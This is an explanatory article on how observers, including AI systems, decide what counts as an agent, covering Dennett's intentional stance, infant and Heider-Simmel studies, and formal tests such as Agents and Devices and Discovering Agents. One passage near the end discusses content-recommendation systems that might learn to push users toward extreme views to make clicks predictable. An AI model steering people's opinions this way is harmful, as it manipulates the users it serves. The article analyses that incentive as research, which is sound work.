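# How AI systems decide which parts of their environment count as agents

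## Agents, objects and the intentional stance

Agency detection means sorting the parts of an environment into agents and non-agents. An agent is a system whose goals explain its behaviour well, such as a person crossing a road or a program playing chess. People do this sorting all day, usually without noticing. An AI system must do it too if it is to predict what will happen in its environment or plan a way through it, whether its designers wrote the rule for sorting or the system learned one from data.

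When a ball rolls and a dog runs down a hallway towards an open door, an observer can predict where both will be half a second later from their position, speed and heading. If someone puts a chair in the way, the ball hits it and stops, but the dog goes round. If someone then shuts the door, the dog turns off through the kitchen, which has another way out to the yard where its food bowl stands. Position, speed and heading are not enough to predict these detours, but an observer who assumes that the dog wants the food can predict both. The same assumption also yields predictions for cases nobody has tried yet, such as what the dog will do if it sees someone carry the bowl upstairs. Assuming that the ball wants to reach the door does not help, because slope and push already determine its path, and the assumption wrongly predicts that the ball will try to get round the chair.

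### Three ways to predict a thing

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to illustrate three "stances" for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but take an impractical amount of work, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't run because it is unplugged. From the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but the prediction holds only while the clock works as designed.

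Taking the intentional stance toward a thing means predicting its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complex by 1971 for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could better predict a program's moves by working out which move would be most rational, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the program had.

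Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes how to use the intentional stance to predict behavior. One first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. By default, one assumes that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief to it requires a special explanation of how the belief arose. For example, one can predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese, without knowing the mouse's training history.

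The intentional stance gives coarse predictions. In a typical chess position, it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It may well predict which side a politician will take in a speech, but not the exact words. However, it takes little effort to apply, and for complicated systems it is often the only method anyone can use.

### Whether the goals are really there

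Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the full sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one. An obvious objection is that this would make everything a believer. One could describe a lectern, for example, as a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move.

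Dennett answers that the intentional stance adds no predictive power in the case of the lectern, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs to fit. In *Get Real* (1994), he adds that any single successful prediction counts for little, and that an open-ended stock of mostly correct predictions distinguishes a believer.

A thermostat is closer to the line between agents and objects. It follows one short rule, switching the boiler on when the temperature falls below the set level. That makes it a device, a system better described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs than by a goal. Dennett still attributes a few belief-like states to it, and he sees no sharp transition between thermostats and people, only increasingly rich connections to the world. Other writers insist that a thermostat merely behaves as if it were an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo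 (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, set this disagreement aside and ask in what sense a system can behave as if it were an agent, which is the starting point of several formal versions of the stance.

A second worry concerns the observer. The 1971 paper had made whether something is an intentional system depend on the strategies of whoever is predicting it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. On that wording, people would seem to have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett admitted that he had invited this reading, but he rejected it. Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors could predict each movement of the fingers and vocal cords, but they would miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose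 whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) then defined what the Martians miss. One can always transmit a picture of 900 black and white dots by listing every dot. If the dots form bars with some errors, one can instead send a shorter message that gives the rule for the bars and lists the exceptions. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs and goals are real in the same way, because they compress a vast amount of detail about nerves and limbs, though with some errors.

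Realists about the mind think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. Their machine takes the conversation so far, finds a listed conversation that begins the same way, and prints the next sentence from it. It would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because it only looks up its replies. He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

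Dennett answers Fodor that behaviour can be orderly without an internal template that matches it. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird spells them out. He dismisses Block's machine as something that, like a cow giving birth to a shark, is logically possible but will never turn up. He also denies that looking up answers is a sign of mindlessness. A ship's navigator reads off positions from tables that somebody computed long before, and those tables store the results of that person's thinking. If we found such a table inside a machine, we might not know who the intelligent agent was, but we could conclude that there was one.

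The two men are closer on this than they sound, because Block also credits the machine's wit to its programmers. They disagree about whether the machine itself counts as an agent. Predictive success cannot settle that, since Block designed his example so that the machine would converse as well as a person. The question can be ignored by someone who only needs to guess the next reply, but not by someone who wants to change the replies or know how the machine would cope with a situation its programmers never listed.

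### What people see in moving things

Psychologists have tested how readily people take the intentional stance, and their experiments are the models for later tests on machines. In the most famous one, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large cardboard triangle, a small one and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. One woman described the film in almost purely geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living beings, nearly always people and in two cases birds, and 19 wrote a connected story.

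A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for safety or to escape the fight. Half described two men fighting over a woman. When 44 others watched the film backwards, all but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

Only the first group bears on whether people attribute goals unprompted. The agreement in the second group suggests that once viewers accept that the shapes are persons, the timing and direction of the movements largely determine what those persons seem to want. Heider and Simmel tentatively suggested that sudden impacts made viewers see a fight and that moving together made the small triangle and the disc look like allies. None of this proves that anyone was fooled. A student can write that a triangle is a bully without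 believing it, and the movements did serve the purpose of the two psychologists, who shifted the cardboard between exposures.

Psychologists study infants' expectations by measuring looking time, on the assumption that babies look longer at what they did not expect. In 1998 Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed nine-month-olds a hand reaching for one of two toys until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions, so that the hand either took its old path to the other toy or a new path to the same toy. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, so they had apparently encoded which toy it reached for more strongly than the path it took. The effect disappeared when an inanimate object about the size of the arm touched the toy instead. Six-month-olds showed the same pattern for a human hand, but not for an inanimate object with finger-like parts that grasped the toy.

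Infants of three months, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, look equally long at both events. Their lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, because *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) found that infants can work out the goals of reaches with no experience of reaching. Skerry and Spelke (2014) date the ability to about the middle of the first year.

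In a 1995 study, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues used animated circles instead of hands. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump, which was now unnecessary, than when it took a straight path they had never seen it take. A second group had first seen the jump with the barrier out of the way, so the jump never had a purpose, and these infants showed no such difference. The infants' response depended on whether the movement was an efficient way to reach the goal, given the obstacles. This is slightly at odds with Woodward's result, in which an object that did not look like a hand failed to produce the effect. Infants seem to use both a thing's appearance and how its path fits its surroundings, and a machine might rely on either.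 Researchers have since shown similar scenes to AI models that interpret video.

Gergely and Csibra concluded from their studies that an infant needs only to relate an action, a goal and the obstacles in between, and does not need to attribute beliefs to the circle.

### Three questions and two errors

Discussions of agency often fail to distinguish three questions: where one thing ends and another begins, whether a thing has goals, and what it believes and wants.

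Most experiments show separate shapes, which settles in advance where each object begins and ends. Finding those boundaries is harder than it looks, as Dennett illustrates with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. The cells don't move, but one cluster of five lit cells re-forms one step further along the diagonal every four ticks. A viewer sees a single object, a "glider", travelling across the screen, although the cells that make it up keep changing. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of gliders. A viewer who saw only cells would have to calculate trillions of them to predict a move that a decent player could guess, but the player would first have to find the chess computer among the cells. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues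 that people build their everyday picture of the world in much this way, by extracting patterns from sensory data.

The dog and the ball differ in whether they have goals, a question the first group of Heider and Simmel's students answered without being asked. Which goals and beliefs a thing has is a separate question that may have no unique answer. Dennett imagines two observers who agree that a woman is an agent but differ over what she believes and wants. Their interpretations predict her behavior about equally well over the years, yet conflict on particular occasions. He holds that no deeper fact need make one of them right.

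An observer can make two kinds of error when sorting agents from objects. A missed agent is an agent that the observer treats as an object or a fixed process. Dennett remarks that one can always decline to take the intentional stance towards a chess computer "and accept its checkmates". A false agent is something to which the observer wrongly attributes goals or a mind, or someone who does not exist. Block recalls a 1960s program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and returning stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Given the same evidence, an observer with a stricter threshold for attributing goals will accept fewer false agents but miss more real ones, so the right threshold depends on how serious each error would be.

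In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. It covers situations nobody has seen the system face, so the dog's policy includes what it would do if the kitchen were shut as well. McGregor and colleagues assume an observer who knows a system's whole policy, but a real observer usually sees only a few of the dog's runs down the hallway. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. For the dog, eating scores high and standing at a closed door scores low. A rational agent picks the actions it expects to lead to high scores.

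Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. In the usual set-up, as McGregor and colleagues describe it, the researcher knows the environment but not the goal. The method can distinguish a dog that wants food from one that wants to go out, but it assumes that there is an agent to study. It could infer from a ball's path down a slope that the ball wants to reach the bottom. That goal would fit the data as well as contentment with its position fits a lectern that never moves.

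## Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system being studied is an agent. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used the technique to test whether a system is one. Their observer uses only the system's behaviour. It calculates how well two explanations, one with goals and one without, would have predicted that behaviour, and converts the comparison into a probability that the system is an agent.

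On this approach, something counts as an agent if a goal explains its behaviour better than a rule from inputs to outputs does. For example, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contains a network that can pick strong moves from the position on the board without searching ahead. Although the network only reacts to its input, writing out the rule it follows would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the explanation "it wants to win at Go" fits in one line.

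### How the test works

Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moved one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. The experimenters steered it along paths they chose and compared the two explanations of each path.

Under the device explanation, the triangle's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are six kinds of cell (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and four moves, which makes 24 contexts. A device is a table that assigns a move to each context, with entries such as "if there is a wall ahead and the last move was up, go left". There are 4^24 such tables, or about 280 trillion.

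The observer does not know which table is right, and it allows for slips. It therefore averages over every possible set of probabilities for the four moves in each context, giving all of them equal weight. Statisticians call a weighted average of models a mixture. This one has a simple form. If the triangle was in a context n times and made the four moves a, b, c and d times, that context contributes

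3! × a! × b! × c! × d! / (n + 3)!

and the product over all contexts is the probability of the whole path.

In the agent explanation, the triangle wants one of the four balloons and knows the map. For each balloon, the observer works out the best move or moves from every cell. The triangle picks a best move except when it errs, at some unknown rate. The observer averages the probability of the triangle's path over all error rates from 0 to 1, and then over the four balloons, each with a weight of 1/4. If every step has a single best move and the triangle always takes it, the average over error rates is 1/(T + 1) for a path of T steps.

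Before it sees the path, the observer considers the two explanations equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed moves on the agent explanation and D is their probability on the device explanation.

### Ten steps to a balloon

Suppose the triangle walks ten steps straight to a balloon. Each step is the only best move, and every step occurs in the same context, with an empty cell ahead and the same last move. The agent explanation gives 1/11 for that balloon, which becomes 1/44 when multiplied by the weight of 1/4. The other balloons add almost nothing if they lie in other directions. The device explanation gives 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 1/44 divided by the sum of 1/44 and 1/286, or about 0.87.

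The gap arises because the agent explanation requires less to be estimated. After n correct steps, it gives the next correct step a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), because it requires estimating only an error rate. The device explanation gives (n + 1)/(n + 4), because it requires estimating which of four moves goes with the context. Because the balloon is unknown, the agent explanation starts behind by a factor of four, but it makes this up by the third step. After ten steps the odds are 6.5 to 1 in its favour, and after twenty they would be about 21 to 1.

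A bend in the route makes far more difference than extra length. Suppose the triangle goes right for five steps, meets a wall, turns up and continues for four more. It has passed through three contexts. The device explanation treats each context separately, with nothing carried over from the others, so the probability it gives the route falls to 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35, or 1/7,840. The agent explanation still gives 1/44, as long as each step was the only best move. The probability that the triangle is an agent therefore rises to about 0.99.

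The formula also deals with empty goals, such as the lectern's contentment with its position. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic result in inverse reinforcement learning: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. For a triangle in the grid with that "goal", all four moves would be equally good, so the goal would give each actual move a probability of only 1/4. Over ten steps, the probability is about one in 11.5 million after averaging over error rates. The goal scores poorly because the test measures how well a goal predicts the actual path, and this one fits every path equally well.

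### What the test made of the paths

Each result below is a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the path's probability with the sign reversed. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable under the explanation with the lower number.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
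| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
| Changing goals midway, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents cannot switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |

The odds favour a device by more than 200 million to one for the circling triangle, and an agent by more than 900 to one for the triangle that goes straight to its balloon. The triangle that takes the slow route to the blue balloon shows why it was worth allowing for errors. The odds favour an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, even though it took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple tables would have got the triangle there at all.

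For the random walk, the test gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but neither explanation fits the moves well. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than both. The test's probability is calculated on the assumption that one of the two explanations is right, so it shows only which of them fits better.

In the last path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before it gets there and goes to another. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, much of this path looks like error, and the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues therefore tried a second version in which an agent may change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so changes become less likely over time. They took the idea from earlier research on how people infer goals from movement. With this addition, the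 odds favour the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one.

The triangle makes the same moves in both versions, so the verdict depends on which kinds of agent the observer can consider. An observer that can consider only agents with fixed goals wrongly concludes, with near certainty, that the triangle is not an agent. Watching for longer would not necessarily correct this, because the observer would treat each further change of goal as more error.

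The wall-following path raises the same doubt. Orseau and colleagues think people will be less tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls" once they see that a simple rule produces the path. They may well be right, but their list of goals contains only the four balloons, so the test compared the simple rule with agents that seek balloons and never with an agent that dislikes walls.

The agents also had abilities that the devices lacked, since they could change goals and knew the whole map. A device saw only one cell ahead and couldn't switch to another table halfway. A table that listed a move for every position on the map could reproduce a direct route exactly, but it would be longer. Richer devices might have narrowed the gap between the two explanations.

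There is also no right answer to check the results against, because the experimenters controlled the triangle. The runs show that the formulas give sensible results on paths that illustrate them well. Orseau and colleagues suggest testing whether the results match human judgements, but they did not do so.

### Later measures

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, but compares it with random chance. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. If we assume that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes errs, the average log probability of its moves is −0.50 at best, compared with −0.69 if we assume that it moves at random. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score the maximum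 of 0.69.

This measure is easier to apply because it needs no list of devices, but it cannot distinguish a planner from a simple rule that happens to lead to the same place. The ten-step walk to the balloon would get the highest possible score, even though "keep going straight" predicts it just as well.

Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera use a similar ratio. One version measures how much more likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate such ratios, first in small artificial decision problems and then in the language model LLaMA-2-7B.

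For the language model, the classifier had to tell whether training had scored the model on every token (a word or part of a word) in each text or on only one chosen at random. It could still do this for models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. But the classifier detected a difference in training. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback, here one scored token per text, as a stand-in for goal-directedness by analogy with their artificial problems, and the experiment does not test that analogy.

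### Asking only for consistency

A second approach checks whether an observer can interpret a system's internal states in terms of beliefs and goals without contradiction, rather than comparing explanations. The interpretation doesn't have to help predict anything. The observer does have to know how the system works inside, and *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) acknowledges that this is a strong assumption.

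Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, started with beliefs alone. The observer chooses an interpretation map, which assigns a belief to each of the system's internal states. A belief here is a set of probabilities for something the system cannot observe directly. The observer also chooses a model of how that hidden thing produces the system's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the result of applying Bayes' rule to the previous state's belief and the input.

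One example is a machine that receives two kinds of input, say heads and tails, and stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by three to one, and a count of zero means even odds between the two. Each head then triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail cuts them to a third, so one can read a count of 2 as odds of 9 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If one instead supposes a bias of two to one, the same count means odds of 4 to 1. Both readings will always be consistent with what the counter does.

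Virgo and colleagues accept that a system's workings alone cannot settle which interpretation is correct. They leave open the possibility that something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions, could settle it. They also show that every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn. At least for machines with finitely many states, a nontrivial interpretation requires some changes of state to be impossible. If any input could take a machine from any state to any other, its states could not track anything.

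The counter has no goals, so it is not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo add goals using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only indirect signs of the true situation and collects rewards over time. A system counts as solving a POMDP if its beliefs update consistently and each output is the best action given its current belief. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it as solving a POMDP.

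Their worked example is a machine whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. It gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. They interpret the number as the probability that a hidden state is the first of two possible states, and the outputs as the solution to a problem Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine never receives rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

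### What consistency lets in

Biehl and Virgo's requirement concerns only the system's inner workings, so an agent may be completely wrong about its surroundings. In the gridworld test, the agents plan with the true map. If the triangle moved to a blank wall because it "believed" a balloon was behind it, the test would count those steps as errors, whereas Biehl and Virgo can treat the triangle as a rational agent with a false belief. The general theory in *Agents and Devices* allows for agents that are uncertain about their environment, but the experiments did not include such agents.

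If consistency is the criterion, a machine with no outputs can also count as an agent, because it can have a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the hidden world. Biehl and Virgo say such actions "remain confined to the interpretation". A test based on observed behaviour could not score this machine because it has no outputs to observe.

Biehl and Virgo's definition is stricter in another respect, because it requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly and actions to be optimal. Under the Bayesian test, the triangle that took 66 steps where 36 would do counts as an agent that wants the blue balloon and often errs. Biehl and Virgo's definition allows no errors, so the triangle would count as an agent only if some other set of beliefs and goals made every detour optimal.

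Such beliefs and goals are easy to invent. Like Orseau and colleagues, McGregor and colleagues examine systems from the outside, but they assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They pair the policy with an imaginary environment that sometimes signals success, and call the policy optimal if no other policy has a better chance of at least one success. The imaginary environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and need not resemble the real one.

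*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that for any deterministic policy (one that leaves nothing to chance), it is possible to construct an environment in which only that policy is optimal. Success remains possible there only while the system follows the policy exactly, and any other move leads to "doom", where success never comes. On this reading, the circling triangle keeps circling because it believes that any other move would make success impossible.

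A policy that involves chance is never the only optimal one, unless there are limits on which policies are possible. It is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well. A well-known puzzle shows how a limit on memory can change this. An absent-minded driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits, so the best policy for a driver without memory is to choose at random.

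McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say that approaches such as Orseau and colleagues' test have to overcome it. If every deterministic system is the perfect agent for some goal, optimal behaviour has no special feature that an observer could detect.

This objection shows that finding a goal that fits the behaviour is not enough to identify an agent. It is less damaging to the Bayesian test, which also takes into account how plausible the goal was beforehand. The goal "Do exactly this, or all is lost" takes as long to write down as the behaviour itself, so an observer that gives less weight to complicated goals gains nothing by using it instead of a table of rules. MacDermott and colleagues say that every measure of goal-directedness needs some defence against such goals. They suggest either penalising complicated utility functions or, as in their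 own measure, scoring goals only on outcomes that exclude the system's own actions.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lists every consistent reading of a system but provides no way to judge which is better or more natural. They doubt that the "doom" reading would be a useful explanation of any real agent, and they suspect that the missing criterion has to do with the limits on an agent's memory and reasoning.

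Beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour when the goal is uncertain. Suppose a system's first move has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, the system enters a place where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the system enters another place, where only action B can bring a first success. The system cannot tell the two places apart. It needs to succeed only once, so it should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first move failed. An observer that thought the system wanted its next action to succeed, whatever the result of the first move, would conclude that it believed it was in the second place, although the chance of that is only 10%.

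### What the observer has to supply

Both approaches start with a system whose boundary is already defined. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, and Biehl and Virgo start from a given machine. Neither approach would help find a glider among the cells of the Game of Life. Abel and colleagues argue that the boundary is a choice, and that different choices can yield different agents. For example, a stick in a person's hand can be counted as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings.

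They conclude that agency always depends on a frame of reference, which also includes a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without such a principle, a rock could count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They think behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent, and they require that a system's own activity change how it processes information. AlphaGo's network would seem to fail that requirement because its weights are fixed after training, yet Orseau and colleagues treat it as a model case of an agent.

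The observer also needs a list of possible goals, and four balloons are a very short list. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that it is unclear how finely to divide goals even for a mouse in a maze, which may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their own definition of agency relative and the resulting probability subjective.

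An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how much a measure of goal-directedness can depend on how the goal is described. They calculated the best policy for reaching a target in a 4 by 10 grid, then enlarged the target from one cell to as many as four. The policy's goal-directedness towards the true target fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway. The score stayed high when they searched instead for the utility function that fitted best, because the policy always went to the nearest target cells and so looked like it was pursuing a narrower goal.

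Finally, the observer needs prior probabilities. If it initially assumed that only one system in a hundred was an agent, then after the ten-step walk it would put the probability of an agent at about 6% instead of 87%. This prior matters less over longer paths, and it would make no practical difference to odds of 700 trillion to one. How the observer weights the individual devices and goals can matter more.

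In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer program could describe, and halve its weight for each extra bit in the program. If computing time is unlimited, one of these programs is a general planner that works out the moves for any goal it is given. The device explanation can then imitate any agent by including the planner, which adds a fixed number of bits, so there is a limit to how much better the agent explanation can do. An observer with unlimited computing power therefore has little need of the intentional stance, like Nozick's Martians.

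One can instead penalise programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty applies to the device explanation and not to the planning in the agent explanation, so "everything may look like an agent". Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by doubling the number of bits counted for each goal. They offer this only as an example, and a different correction would change which systems count as agents.

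## Testing for agency by changing what actions lead to

Orseau and colleagues' test uses only what a system actually does, so something that produces a result by luck can look purposeful. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as an agent trying to stop it would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

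In the main example from "Discovering Agents", a mouse starts in the middle square of a row of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Choosing right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left finds it 30% of the time.

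If someone moves the cheese or reverses the slipping, the best choice flips. If both happen at once, it flips back.

| Chance of keeping its footing | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Finds cheese by going right | Finds cheese by going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

If p is the chance that the mouse keeps its footing and q the chance that the cheese is on the right, going right succeeds with probability ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½). Right is the better choice when p and q are both above one half or both below it. A small change in either may therefore not change what a rational mouse does. For example, if q is 0.9 and slipperier ice lowers p from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 58% of the time, so the mouse should still go right. An experimenter who tried only small changes could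 fail to detect that the mouse is an agent.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. An experimenter can tell a person about it, but a mouse has to learn from repeated rounds. It has a chance to adapt if the experimenter moves the cheese in every round. If the experimenter moves it in only one round, after the mouse has formed a habit, the mouse will go right as usual, and that is no evidence against its being an agent.

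### Reading agents off experiments

Kenton and colleagues build this distinction into their model. Object-level variables describe what happens in one round: which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. Picking the mouse up and putting it on the left intervenes on an object-level variable, while making the ice more slippery in every round intervenes on a mechanism.

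Their first algorithm takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. Most physical systems have no arrows between mechanisms. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in a flat country and a mountainous one. The mouse's policy, however, responds both to the ice and to where the cheese usually is.

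These two arrows do not yet show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be in a particular square. To find out, the algorithm cuts some connections. For example, experimenters could hand out cheese at a fixed rate wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to care about slipping, so its policy stops responding to the ice. Its response to the cheese does not depend on anything later in the model, because nothing comes after the cheese.

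A second check cuts the effects of the choice. If going left or right no longer moves the mouse anywhere, an agent should stop responding to where the cheese is, because its choice can no longer help it get the cheese. An arrow between mechanisms is a terminal edge if it survives the first cut and disappears with the second. It runs from something the agent wants for its own sake to the agent's policy for pursuing it.

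The second algorithm then labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. For the mouse, the choice of direction is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither.

The procedure can find more than one agent inside what looks like a single system. In one common design for reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error to collect reward, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If the experimenters change how actions affect the world, the critic's predictions change, but the actor responds only if those predictions do. The algorithms therefore find two agents, one whose goal is to take actions the critic rates highly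 and one whose goal is to predict accurately. In a model with fewer variables, the same system is a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. Treating only the critic as an agent would be a mistake, because it would imply that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to systems that recommend content. Such a system might learn to push users towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues had suggested that it should instead maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, arguing that it would then have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model was made. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the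 model, and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, as an agent seeking that influence would.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the right decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility directly, and separate agents' decisions and utilities form separate groups.
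- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent plays its best response to the others.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks between them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

They consider the first assumption the most restrictive and give two cases where it fails. If a person and a robot assistant share the same goal, the algorithms merge them into one agent. If an agent can influence its own payoff only through its effect on another agent's policy, the algorithms miss it and treat its choice as a chance event.

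They call the other assumptions more benign, which is fair for a simulation or a thought experiment. Real animals and machines often violate the second one because they adapt slowly or only roughly. A mouse might never notice that one side succeeds 58% of the time and the other 42%. The fifth assumption fails wherever experimenters have limited control, as on a public road. The fourth is a main reason the algorithms avoid false agents, because it assumes that only a decision could respond in this way. Without these assumptions, the algorithms can still find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about and the agent can respond to the changes, but they may also produce false agents.

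Another obstacle is the amount of computation the method needs. In a discussion of the forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which presents the paper, the post's author, zac_kenton, estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but ruling out an arrow between two variables may require trying every combination of settings of the others. With 20 variables that have two settings each, there are 262,144 combinations for every pair.

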